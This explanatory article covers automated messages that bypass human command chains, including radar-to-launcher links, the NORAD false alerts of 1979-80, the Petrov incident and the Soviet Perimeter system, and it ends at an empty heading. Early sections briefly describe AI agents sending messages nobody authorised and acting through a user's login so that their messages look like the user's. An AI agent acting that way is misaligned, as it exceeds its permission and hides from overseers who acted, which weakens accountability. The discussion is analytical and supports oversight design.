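# Automated machine-to-machine messages that bypass human command chains, and who answers for them

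## What it means for a machine to send a message without a human sender

A machine-sent message is one that a system composes and transmits without a person deciding to send that particular message, although people designed the system and switched it on. Air defence radars send such messages to missile batteries, crashed cars send them to emergency call centres, and AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task by using tools, including tools that send messages) send them to people and to each other. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2024), from the United Nations commission on trade law, similarly defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can act without a natural person having to review the action or step in.

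Such messages cause the most difficulty in organisations that normally require a person's approval. Armed forces do this through a chain of command, the line of people who pass orders down and reports up. When a lieutenant signs an order, it is usually easy to tell who sent it, who authorised it and who answers for the result, but when a machine sends a message, those questions can have three different answers or no clear answer.

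### One message in seven stages

One example is a radar that reports an aircraft to a missile battery, roughly as the U.S. Army's trailer-mounted Sentinel does. According to *Sentinel*, a short official description of the equipment, the radar automatically detects, tracks, classifies, identifies and reports targets to air defence weapons and commanders. The report goes through seven stages.

1. *Trigger.* An aircraft enters the radar's coverage, and its echo crosses a threshold that engineers set in the software.
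2. *Composition.* The software joins successive echoes into a track and labels it. The U.S. Army, in its air and missile defence manual FM 3-01 (2020), separates several tasks here: classification (is it a cruise missile or a helicopter?), discrimination (is it real or a decoy?) and identification (is it friendly or hostile?). A mistake in any of them goes into the message.
3. *Release.* Someone or something settles that the message may leave. An operator can do it by pressing a key. In an automatic link a rule does it, for instance "report every track not labelled friendly". The right to make this decision is release authority.
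4. *Transmission.* The report travels by data radio, either to the computers of a command post or straight to the weapon crews.
5. *Authentication.* The battery's equipment checks that the report came from the radar it names and that nobody altered it on the way. Usually this means checking a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced.
6. *Action by the receiver.* The crew turn the launcher, ask for permission, or fire. In some systems a computer does these things for them.
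7. *Record.* The equipment stores what happened in an audit log, a record of who or what did what, when and under which permission. The last item is easy to leave out. A log that holds only the track and the time lets an investigator prove that the report went out, but not who had allowed it.

A person can decide whether to release a message, whether to act on it, both, or neither. Public argument about automated weapons is mostly about the decision to act, although a wrong report may already have misled the person making it.

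### What each echelon does

In the U.S. Army's scheme, the joint force commander first holds the right to approve an engagement and may delegate it down through the theatre, regional and sector air defence commanders towards the brigades, battalions and batteries. The Army calls this chain of commanders who can authorise engagements the "kill chain". A report gets four things when it passes through a working echelon.

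A message that passes through people gets checked for errors. In an Army fire control element, the people responsible for the surveillance picture and for identification can compare one radar's track with what other sensors show. If only one radar sees a false echo, they may catch it before it is passed on.

A message that passes through an officer also gets the officer's judgement. The officer may know that a rescue flight is due or that the enemy has been sending decoys all week, but the radar software has no field for either fact. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect machines to speed up observation, orientation and action, but think decisions will still need human judgement and professional experience.

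A battery that detects a hostile aircraft also needs permission to shoot at it. Someone with engagement authority has to give that permission, either for that specific aircraft or in advance.

Finally, the echelon gives others a named person to question. Under Army rules, commanders may delegate authority but not responsibility, and they remain accountable to their superiors for whatever happens, or fails to happen, in their command. The Army manual describes accountability as "answerability".

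All of this takes time, and an echelon can exist on the organisation chart without doing any of it. If the battalion's computer forwards every track and nobody at battalion reads them, the battalion has only relayed the report.

### Three ways round the chain

"Bypassing the chain of command" covers three separate things.

- *Unattended release*: no person releases the message.
- *Skipped echelon*: the message goes past one or more levels that would ordinarily have handled it.
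- *Automatic action*: no person stands between receipt and what the receiving system does.

None of these implies another. Each can be present or absent, so a single link from radar to launcher can take eight forms.

| Unattended release | Skipped echelon | Automatic action | What happens on the radar link |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | An operator sends the track to battalion, an officer there passes it on, and the crew decide whether to fire |
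| yes | no | no | The radar reports to battalion by itself; the officer and the crew do the rest |
| no | yes | no | An operator radios the crew directly, and they decide |
| no | no | yes | An operator and a battalion officer both handle the track; the launcher fires on receipt |
| yes | yes | no | The radar reports straight to the crew, and they decide |
| yes | no | yes | The radar reports to battalion by itself, an officer forwards the track, and the launcher fires on receipt |
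| no | yes | yes | An operator sends the track straight to a launcher that fires on receipt |
| yes | yes | yes | The radar reports straight to a launcher that fires on receipt |

Sentinel can work in the fifth way. Its data reach weapons that fire the Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft missile, either through the Army's forward air defence command system or, according to *Sentinel*, "directly". That combination is much less alarming than the one in the last row, though both count as machine-sent messages that skip an echelon.

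Commanders can authorise a bypass, so it is not the same as disobedience. The U.S. Army does so for the Avenger, a vehicle that carries Stinger missiles, and for C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Their targets arrive too fast for a request to travel up the kill chain and back, so the Army delegates those engagements to the lowest level its standing rules allow.

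### How much a person decided

The three bypasses describe a message's route. Separately, a message can have one of three degrees of human decision behind it.

At one end, a person approves each message and answers for it, but may have had no real chance to decide otherwise. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) contrasts a person who understands the inputs and can shape the output with one who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. Both approve every case. DiNapoli borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the human operator nearest the accident while the people who designed the system escape blame.

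In the middle, a person has set a standing authorisation, which is permission given in advance for a system to send or act whenever stated conditions are met. Air defence has long worked this way. The Army's positive control relies on live tracking and fire control orders, while procedural control relies on orders that commanders agreed and published beforehand, such as identification criteria and rules of engagement. An investigator can again name a person, but that person approved a rule, perhaps months earlier, and never saw the message. The investigator then has to ask whether the rule covered this case, whether it was still in force, and whether the person who approved it should have foreseen the result.

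In the most extreme cases, nobody foresaw the message. A software fault may have produced it, or an AI agent may have sent it as a step towards a broader goal. The manufacturer, the operator and the user each permitted something, but none of them permitted this message, so it is hard to identify anyone who decided to send it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add that when agents from several organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

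The line between the last two degrees is blurry, because a standing authorisation as wide as "Report anything suspicious" covers messages that the person who gave it never imagined. A workable test is whether that person would recognise the message as the kind of thing they had permitted.

Military writers usually describe human control of machines in terms of a loop. Simonetti and Tripodi use definitions by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in which a human is *in the loop* when the machine performs its function and then waits for human input before continuing. A human is *on the loop* when the machine runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, and *out of the loop* when no person can intervene.

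DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop these terms. He argues convincingly that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws the loop. In his example of adaptive cruise control, the driver is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping distance from the vehicle ahead. The radar link has the same ambiguity. An operator who watches the radar send reports automatically is on the loop for release, while the crew member who decides to fire is in the loop for action. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum quality for the human part, so an operator who isn't paying attention still counts. The terms remain useful if one always names the function they refer to.

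On-the-loop supervision, in which a person monitors a system and can intervene, suits messages less well than weapons. The supervisor can stop a slow process halfway, but a data message arrives almost at once. In practice, a person who monitors release can stop only the next message and send a correction for the last.

### Genuine, permitted and answered for

Authentication is proof that a message came from the claimed source and was not altered. Authorisation is permission for the message's content or action from someone entitled to give it. Suppose the commander has authorised the radar only to report tracks, but after a faulty software update it sends the launcher an order to fire. The order carries the radar's own valid code and nobody has tampered with it, so a launcher that checks only the code will fire even though nobody authorised the order.

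*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in office software, where an agent may hold a valid token (a digital credential) and still lack the authority for the request it is making. The paper connects this gap to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which an intermediary puts its own authority behind a request whose originator had none. If the battalion's computer forwards the radar's faulty order to the launcher under the battalion's own code, the order will pass even a check on the sender's permissions, because the battalion is allowed to give orders.

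A crew may also receive an authorised order that they cannot authenticate, for example when a commander with the authority to order an engagement has to send the order over a damaged radio that cannot carry the code. A message can pass both tests and still be false, since neither test establishes whether there is an aircraft.

Attribution is also distinct from accountability. Attribution establishes which system, organisation, state or person a message or act belongs to. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. The UNCITRAL model law separates the two, though only for contracts. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome is not by itself a ground for denying attribution. The same article leaves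 the legal consequences to other law. An optional article would stop the other party from relying on an attributed action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

On the radar link, attribution might establish only that a report came from the second battery's radar. Neither that fact nor the radar's code determines whether the battery commander, the officer who wrote the reporting rule or the office that accepted the software must explain the report. AI agents can make attribution itself unclear, because an agent that works through its user's login sends messages that look to the receiver like the user's. For this reason, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent.

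### The case for such links and the case against

Speed is the usual argument, and for some targets it is decisive. DiNapoli recounts that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air defence command NORAD, told the U.S. Senate in 2020 that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, Watling thinks that a human in the loop would usually not be viable, and would instead have people on the loop supervise AI tools and judge the tools by their results.

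A direct link also keeps warnings reaching the batteries when the battalion loses communications. If a battalion officer had to approve every warning, the warnings would stop. Headquarters and their networks are obvious targets, and the U.S. Army lists command nodes among the targets of electronic and cyber attacks.

Machines also copy more accurately than people do. Someone who reads coordinates off a screen and speaks them into a radio will sometimes swap two digits, and each relay adds another chance of error. A data link removes most of those errors. It can also keep a record far more reliable than the memories of tired people, so automation need not weaken accountability.

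Exact copying also spreads errors. NORAD's false alerts of June 1980 began when a failed chip put false missile counts into routine line-test messages, which had the format of attack warnings but should have shown zero missiles. With nobody in between, an error in one system can set off the next, and so on. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-accredited air power centre, raises the danger of such cascade failures for weapons with no human in the loop. Skipping echelons is also risky, and it can happen down the chain of command as well as up. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that leaders who can see the whole battlefield on a screen will start directing small units themselves and stop listening to the staffs who advise them.

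Much of the disagreement is about how much of an echelon's work people can do in advance. They can do a good deal of it by setting identification criteria that catch some errors and by having a named person sign a standing authorisation that grants permission. They cannot judge the unusual case in advance, because nobody yet knows what it will be. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the U.S. National Defense University, argues that the danger comes from weakening human engagement and diffuse responsibility, not from greater autonomy in itself. That seems right for links that end with a person. A false track takes some of an alert crew's attention, but they may well spot the mistake. The argument is less reassuring for a launcher that fires on receipt, where even an engaged supervisor may have only a second or two to notice that the rule did not foresee this case.

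## Automatic attack warnings: the NORAD false alerts of 1979 and 1980

Twice in the first week of June 1980, American nuclear commanders received automated messages falsely showing a Soviet missile attack. People decided how to respond to the messages, so no weapons fired automatically, but bomber crews did start their engines.

The messages came from NORAD, the joint U.S. and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado that watched for missile attacks. NORAD judged whether an attack was under way, and other commands decided how to respond.

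### How a warning travelled

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the alerts, describes a system that used two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile.

The satellites and PAVE PAWS, a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. The other radars sent data only to NORAD. They included BMEWS, the first radars that would detect land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union. NORAD's computers analysed all the data and sent the results to the other three posts.

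A minicomputer between NORAD's main computer and those posts put the results into message form. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained its role to President Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo written the day after the second June alert. The minicomputer's messages went straight onto the screens at the other posts. NORAD's own screen got its data by a different route, so the false numbers never appeared there. Hart and Goldwater add that NORAD had no way of knowing what it was transmitting.

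NORAD's officers also judged how far to trust a warning. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, lists these "confidence assessments" separately from the warning messages. The message reached SAC at once, without anyone releasing it and before the officers had assessed it.

### Twos among the zeros

The fault arose from a message that NORAD sent continuously down its warning lines to show the other posts that the lines worked. Otherwise, a line used only during an attack could have broken without anyone noticing.

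1. The sensors detect nothing, and the main computer has no attack to report.
2. The minicomputer composes the routine line-test message. It has the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.
3. A failing component replaces some of the zeros with 2s, at random.
4. The message leaves, because no software compares it with the data that went in.
5. The screen at the other end displays 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

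Authentication would not have exposed the error. If the minicomputer had added a code after corrupting the numbers, the wrong numbers would have passed the check. A useful check has to be computed from the main computer's data before that data reaches the component that might fail.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, and the evidence for that is good but incomplete. Ford Aerospace and NORAD engineers concluded that the chip had caused the June alerts and ruled out tarnish on its pins. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Screens also displayed the numbers 6 and 9,000, which stray 2s in place of zeros cannot produce. Either the chip wrote other digits too, or something else was wrong.

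### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the alternate centre's screen showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone acted on them, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

Six days later, the numbers lasted longer. Most of the times below come from Brown's memo, but the aircraft launch time comes from *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD officer's talking paper.

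| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200. The other centres show none |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles. The duty officer there convenes a conference, and soon the screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have all already landed |
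| 26 | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post, after the Pentagon has upgraded the conference |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers told Hart and Goldwater's staff that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data on its screens were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers. Duty officers also had plenty of practice at telling real signals from false ones. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and 78 about possible threats to North America.

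The alert nevertheless went on for half an hour, because the commands had tied their actions to signals rather than to what their officers believed. SAC's duty officer had a standing instruction to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a second memo to Carter, explains that the United States no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, so the bombers on the ground had to be ready to leave before missiles arrived, however doubtful the warning. This was sensible, but it left the officer little to decide, much like DiNapoli's operator who presses a button whenever a red light comes on.

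Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because the Pentagon's duty officer had upgraded the meeting to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people and set off steps to protect the forces. According to Senators Hart and Goldwater, he upgraded it to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. By their account, the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

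People handled every step of this cascade after the first message, each following a reasonable rule, and an officer could still interrupt it. The president's emergency aircraft near Washington taxied into position for take-off, but the senior watch officer held it there once the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, according to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser sent to the Defense Department (Brzezinski, 1980).

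### The repeat on 6 June

After the first alert, NORAD installed software to catch the error if it recurred. It also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault, while the lines to the other posts were still live. The fault recurred, and the new software failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and a few seconds later the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020.

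SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. Its instruction to respond to any indication still stood, despite three days of evidence that the link was unreliable. The Pentagon convened a conference within two minutes, NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood down 17 minutes after the first false number. GAO lists this date among the threat assessment conferences, apparently by mistake. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written the same day, records that the response stopped below the level of a threat assessment conference, which matches Hart and Goldwater's list.

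NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which bypassed the minicomputer. As a result, its staff lost some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail.

### A more convincing false attack

The alert of 9 November 1979 had a different cause. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow entered the live warning system. This time the attack appeared on NORAD's own screens as well as those at SAC and the Pentagon. Wright (2015) stresses in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the screens unmistakably showed the pattern of an all-out strike. In June 1980 officers could see that the numbers on two screens disagreed. Test scenarios are written to be coherent, so in 1979 officers could identify the false alarm only by checking the sensors.

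Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency aircraft took off without him. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. By Brzezinski's account, which the former official Robert Gates retold years later, the call cancelling the alarm came one minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter.

It is unclear how far NORAD itself was deceived, because the accounts are hard to reconcile. Its officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning very probably false. But according to another page from the National Security Archive, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway".

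No one established exactly how the test data got through. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force chief of staff in March that four months of investigation had not reproduced the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, and wrote that strict safeguards would prevent a repetition. The false counts of 28 May appeared less than eleven weeks later. His safeguards were aimed at test data, which played no part in the new fault.

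### What the repairs changed

The changes made after the false alerts applied to different stages of a warning message's path. GAO lists those that NORAD made after June 1980, as well as the separate test site that followed the November 1979 alert. Hart and Goldwater, along with the White House fact sheet, describe others at the receiving end.

| Repair | Stage |
|---|---|
| A separate site for testing software, to keep test data out of the live system | Trigger |
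| Line-test messages in an ordinary communications format, with no space for missile counts | Composition |
| Software that follows each message through its preparation and compares the output with the input | Composition |
| A screen at NORAD that shows what it is transmitting | Release |
| Release of all outgoing warnings by NORAD's commander | Release |
| A secure telephone link kept open between the command posts | Transmission, by a second route |
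| Comparison of NORAD's message with direct sensor data before SAC alerts its crews | Action by the receiver |

The new test format was probably the best of these, because it prevented a corrupted line test from turning into an attack warning, while most of the others only detect such an error. It also made a simple alarm possible, since the command post would know that a real warning had gone out if NORAD's equipment sent any message containing missile numbers.

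With the screen alone, an officer would have seen a false warning only as it was sent. Giving the commander release authority meant that a person decided before transmission, but this took time. Land-based missiles needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and submarine-launched ones could arrive much sooner. The delay mattered less because SAC could still see data from the satellites and PAVE PAWS over direct lines, without waiting for NORAD.

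SAC's new instruction was the repair that dealt with the unnecessary alerts themselves. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer now had to compare the two sources "under most conditions". Budura's paper gives a stricter rule, under which SAC would not change its posture until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report by an assistant secretary, describes a clarifying message on 12 June and a conference call the next day to make sure that all the commands understood the new procedures.

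None of the changes on GAO's list deals with keeping records of false data. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that equipment might send false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of these incidents before June 1980. When 2,020 missiles appeared on the displays on 28 May, there was no file of earlier cases to compare them with.

### Who answered for the alerts

Investigators traced the June messages to one minicomputer at NORAD and, with somewhat less certainty, to one chip inside it. It was harder to determine who was accountable, because the chip's failure did not explain why a line test looked like an attack warning.

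Hart and Goldwater were satisfied with the people on duty. They judged that "the total system worked properly", since officers had recognised the false data and prevented anything irrevocable. They also considered SAC's decision to alert its crews prudent. But they worried about how the system was organised. SAC managed the sensors, a second command managed the communications, a third ran the post at Cheyenne Mountain, and a fourth developed new equipment. The senators found no evidence that this division had contributed to the June alerts, but they wanted one commander to manage the resources. They still wanted the judgement that an attack was under way kept separate from the decision on how to respond.

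They also blamed slow procurement rules for NORAD's outdated computers and proposed an exemption. GAO disagreed, finding no link between procurement law and the false alerts, which it attributed to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing warnings. GAO did find that management was fragmented among eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD, but it linked this to the years of delay in the computer programme rather than to the false alerts.

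People had chosen to test the lines with blank attack warnings and had accepted software that didn't check its own output, but neither report names them or recommends action against any individual. In the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan objects that defence officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when the organisation had failed. The funding history of the test computer supports his view. NORAD had asked for a separate machine before November 1979 and had been refused for lack of funds. After the alert, the government found $16 million for a test site. It is much easier to ask someone to explain the decision to refuse that request than to explain a worn-out circuit.

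Officials gave some explanations within the chain of command. Hartinger reported to the Air Force chief of staff, and Brown told President Carter that the situation was "very serious". He advised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" but to make the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

### What waited for Petrov

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives a less dramatic account of it than the usual story, in which Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war by stopping a computer's warning from reaching his superiors. Podvig relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents are available.

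Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the early-warning satellites. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The computer automatically passed the alarm to the command post of the early-warning army, and Podvig thinks it then went automatically through the rest of the chain to the General Staff. Petrov did not hold back the alarm, but the assessment had to wait for him.

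Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellites' visual images did not confirm a launch. He also doubted that the United States would attack without warning, or with so few missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. He reported that the alarm was false, and his report followed the alarm up the chain of command. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

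In both countries, the machine's warning went out before a person had judged it. Petrov could see the alarm he was contradicting, which gave him an advantage over NORAD's officers in June 1980, who had to reassure people about numbers that were not on their own screen.

The Soviet procedure also demanded less of the people who received a warning. The General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch order. On the alarm alone, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which prepares the system to carry a launch order but launches nothing. Podvig therefore considers the danger exaggerated, and he finds no evidence that the General Staff thought of acting. His argument is persuasive as long as leaders follow the procedure, but he warns that nobody can predict how a serious crisis would affect their judgement.

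The Soviet Union had a false alert similar to the one in November 1979. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked, without telling his superiors. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack went to every higher command centre. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In this case, the commander was clearly the person to ask for an explanation.

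A Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s produced a false order rather than a false warning. An automated message instructed about thirty command centres of the missile forces to go on combat alert. One division obeyed, while all the others recognised the mistake and ignored it, though units able to ignore a false order might also ignore a real one. They could ignore this order because it reached people first, whereas Perimeter, a Soviet system for relaying launch orders by rocket, could bypass every intermediate command centre and send orders directly to the missile silos.

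## Launch orders relayed by machines: Perimeter and its American counterpart

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because only its top leaders could order a nuclear strike, and a surprise attack on Moscow might kill them first. Washington was just as exposed. According to Blair's *MAD Fiction* (2014), American presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, while Soviet leaders, unwilling to share that authority, dug deep bunkers and built a "dead hand" apparatus.

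Both countries also put radio transmitters on rockets to carry orders if an attack destroyed the other links. Specialists agree on this but disagree about whether Perimeter only relayed human decisions or could also order a launch when nobody was left to decide.

### From activation to launch

Very little of the evidence comes from documents. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, states in a note that almost no information exists about the Russian command system. The chapter relies mainly on a book by Blair and on the writings of Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter. Podvig's 2025 paper cites Yarynich for many of the same steps, so accounts that agree may come from the same few people.

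By these accounts, the system works as follows.

1. *Activation.* In a crisis, the supreme commander gives a command centre advance permission to retaliate, probably along with the preliminary command that readies the launch network. This step rests on Yarynich and Blair.
2. *Detection of explosions.* Sensors have to register nuclear explosions on national territory. The chapter mentions seismic detectors, with an "apparently". Light, radiation and air pressure come from interviews.
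3. *Check for contact.* Equipment has to confirm that the supreme commander is out of reach. Podvig adds that a reserve post would also have to establish the loss of the General Staff's central command post. Yarynich told the magazine *Wired* that if the lines to the General Staff still worked and no more signs of attack came, probably for 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down. The time limit rests on that interview.
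4. *Transfer of authority.* The command centre can now order a launch with its own codes. Interviews are the only basis for the usual picture of duty officers in a bunker, and they differ. In a summary of the *Wired* article by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, authority passes to a single man with a launch button. The journalist David Hoffman describes three officers in a globe-shaped bunker.
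5. *Broadcast.* Command rockets take off and transmit the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. This is the best-documented step, because the chapter can also cite a published history of the rocket centre in Dnipro.
6. *Launch.* Missiles in silos can launch on receipt, without their regimental crews. Blair and Podvig both accept this.

### The exercise of November 1984

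The most detailed description of Perimeter in use is in Blair's *New York Times* article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first sent the second its launch order.

The General Staff began the exercise by sending an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes without which lower levels of command normally cannot launch missiles, so the station could act alone. The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket, a converted SS-20 missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

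If Blair's account is right, the exercise showed that a rocket could relay a launch order to a distant missile and that the missile would launch in response. It could not show that the system would issue such an order unprompted, because the General Staff had planned and started the test. American tracking confirms the two flights, but Blair's account of events on the ground is based on his interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. He says U.S. officials corroborated key details but does not specify which.

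### How automatic it was

Blair describes a system that needed very little from people once they had switched it on. A small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but the rest was "totally automated". If the equipment detected that contact with the General Staff had broken and that nuclear weapons were exploding nearby, it generated a launch order with unlock codes. It sent the order through a buried antenna to rockets up to 600 miles away, which recorded it and launched automatically.

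Podvig thinks that Blair conflates two kinds of automation. In the comments under his blog post *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig agrees that individual missiles could launch without their crews, but denies that Perimeter had an automatic response. Both men accept that the order skipped levels of command and that the missiles acted on it automatically. They disagree about whether a person had to send the order.

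Podvig's best evidence is a Communist Party document from 1985. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Leaders would have activated this system in a crisis and notified the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on Moscow. Belyakov was well placed to know what Soviet industry had built, and he would hardly have complained about the neglect of a system that was already in service. The document is also the only evidence in the dispute written at the time for another purpose. But it doesn't rule out that a later government adopted the idea.

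The 2001 chapter adds that the designers originally planned an automatic mode. Once the leader had activated the command post, the rockets would have launched unless a stop order arrived within a set time. According to the chapter, the planners rejected this because they feared nobody might be able to stop the process once it had begun.

Former officials gave contradictory answers when the American contractor BDM interviewed them in the early 1990s. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch everything automatically after activation. Vitaly Katayev, a senior Party adviser on arms, called it operational but not completely automatic. General Andrian Danilevich remembered the General Staff dropping the idea as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected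 the automatic design on Korobushin's advice, although Korobushin himself told the interviewers that it existed.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that at least one person was in the bunker. Yarynich and Hoffman both describe one or more people there, and even Blair's version includes a small team. By 2007 Blair was speaking of "semi-automatic" retaliation, although in 2014 he again wrote of an apparatus that "automated retaliation". It is harder to establish whether those officers could refuse to launch, and Podvig calls their degree of autonomy "unknown". If their orders were to launch whenever three lamps lit up, they would have added little judgement to the sensor readings.

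Yarynich also defended the system as a safeguard. A leader who received a doubtful warning, like those from NORAD in 1979 and 1980, might otherwise have felt forced to launch before it was too late. He could instead switch on Perimeter and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. This is a serious argument, because Perimeter removes the main reason for acting on an unconfirmed alarm. But the argument holds only if the system is less likely to err than a frightened leader, and nobody outside Russia can check that.

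### A recorded voice on a Minuteman

The U.S. Emergency Rocket Communications System did a similar job with more people involved. It used six Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Blair points out that the rockets usually depended on a command aircraft, so it is wrong to think they could have stood in for one that failed to send the launch order.

An airborne command post from Strategic Air Command would fly to the area and radio the order to all the Minuteman crews. The crews in charge of the six special rockets also had to read the same string of letters and numbers aloud into a device that stored their voices in the rocket's transmitter, then fire the rocket. Blair writes that the Air Force picked crew members for their sonorous voices. The aircraft could also load a message and fire a rocket without the crews, but less reliably.

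People had therefore composed and recorded the American message and launched the rocket that broadcast it. Someone also had to hear the message and decide how to respond. Perimeter's rockets transmitted signals that could launch missiles directly, so the last human decision might come before the rocket took off, with no crew in the silos' launch centres to question it.

American missiles also have some automation. Normally, more than one Minuteman crew must "vote" for a launch. If only one two-person crew votes, a timer starts, and after at least 30 minutes the whole squadron of fifty missiles launches unless another surviving crew vetoes it. Under the rejected plan for Perimeter, silence also counted as consent, but the Minuteman timer starts only after two people have decided to carry out an order.

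### What a valid launch code proves

A launch order needs authentication because a false one could start a war. In the early Soviet missile force, the General Staff gave the units codes in advance, and the units compared them with the codes in any launch order they received.

Later Soviet launch orders contained several codes. One confirmed that the order was authentic, which helped a crew recognise a forgery. Another selected the mode of operation. Release codes unlocked the weapons, so a crew physically could not launch without permission.

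A valid launch code does not prove that the head of state gave the order. Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russian and American militaries both held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, despite the widespread belief that only their presidents did. A missile crew could have verified that an order came from the high command without knowing whether the president had approved it.

A valid code also cannot prove that the decision was sound. A former participant told Podvig that Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But if a leader believes a false warning and orders retaliation, the launch is authorised and every code is correct.

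According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the Soviet supreme commander could issue a launch order only after the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, staff at the central command post would have had to generate this signal by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. This kept one leader from starting a war alone, but it did not protect against a false alarm that appeared on both the satellites and the radars, because the false signal would have allowed a launch order.

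Blair recounts that a secret Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could take over the main radio site that sent launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. He does not explain whether they could also have produced valid codes. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an order that arrived unexpectedly, even if it was authenticated. The Air Force did not do the same for its Minuteman crews. A submarine could safely delay a launch for a while, but missiles in silos might have been destroyed in a surprise attack before they could be launched.

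### Officers with authority in advance

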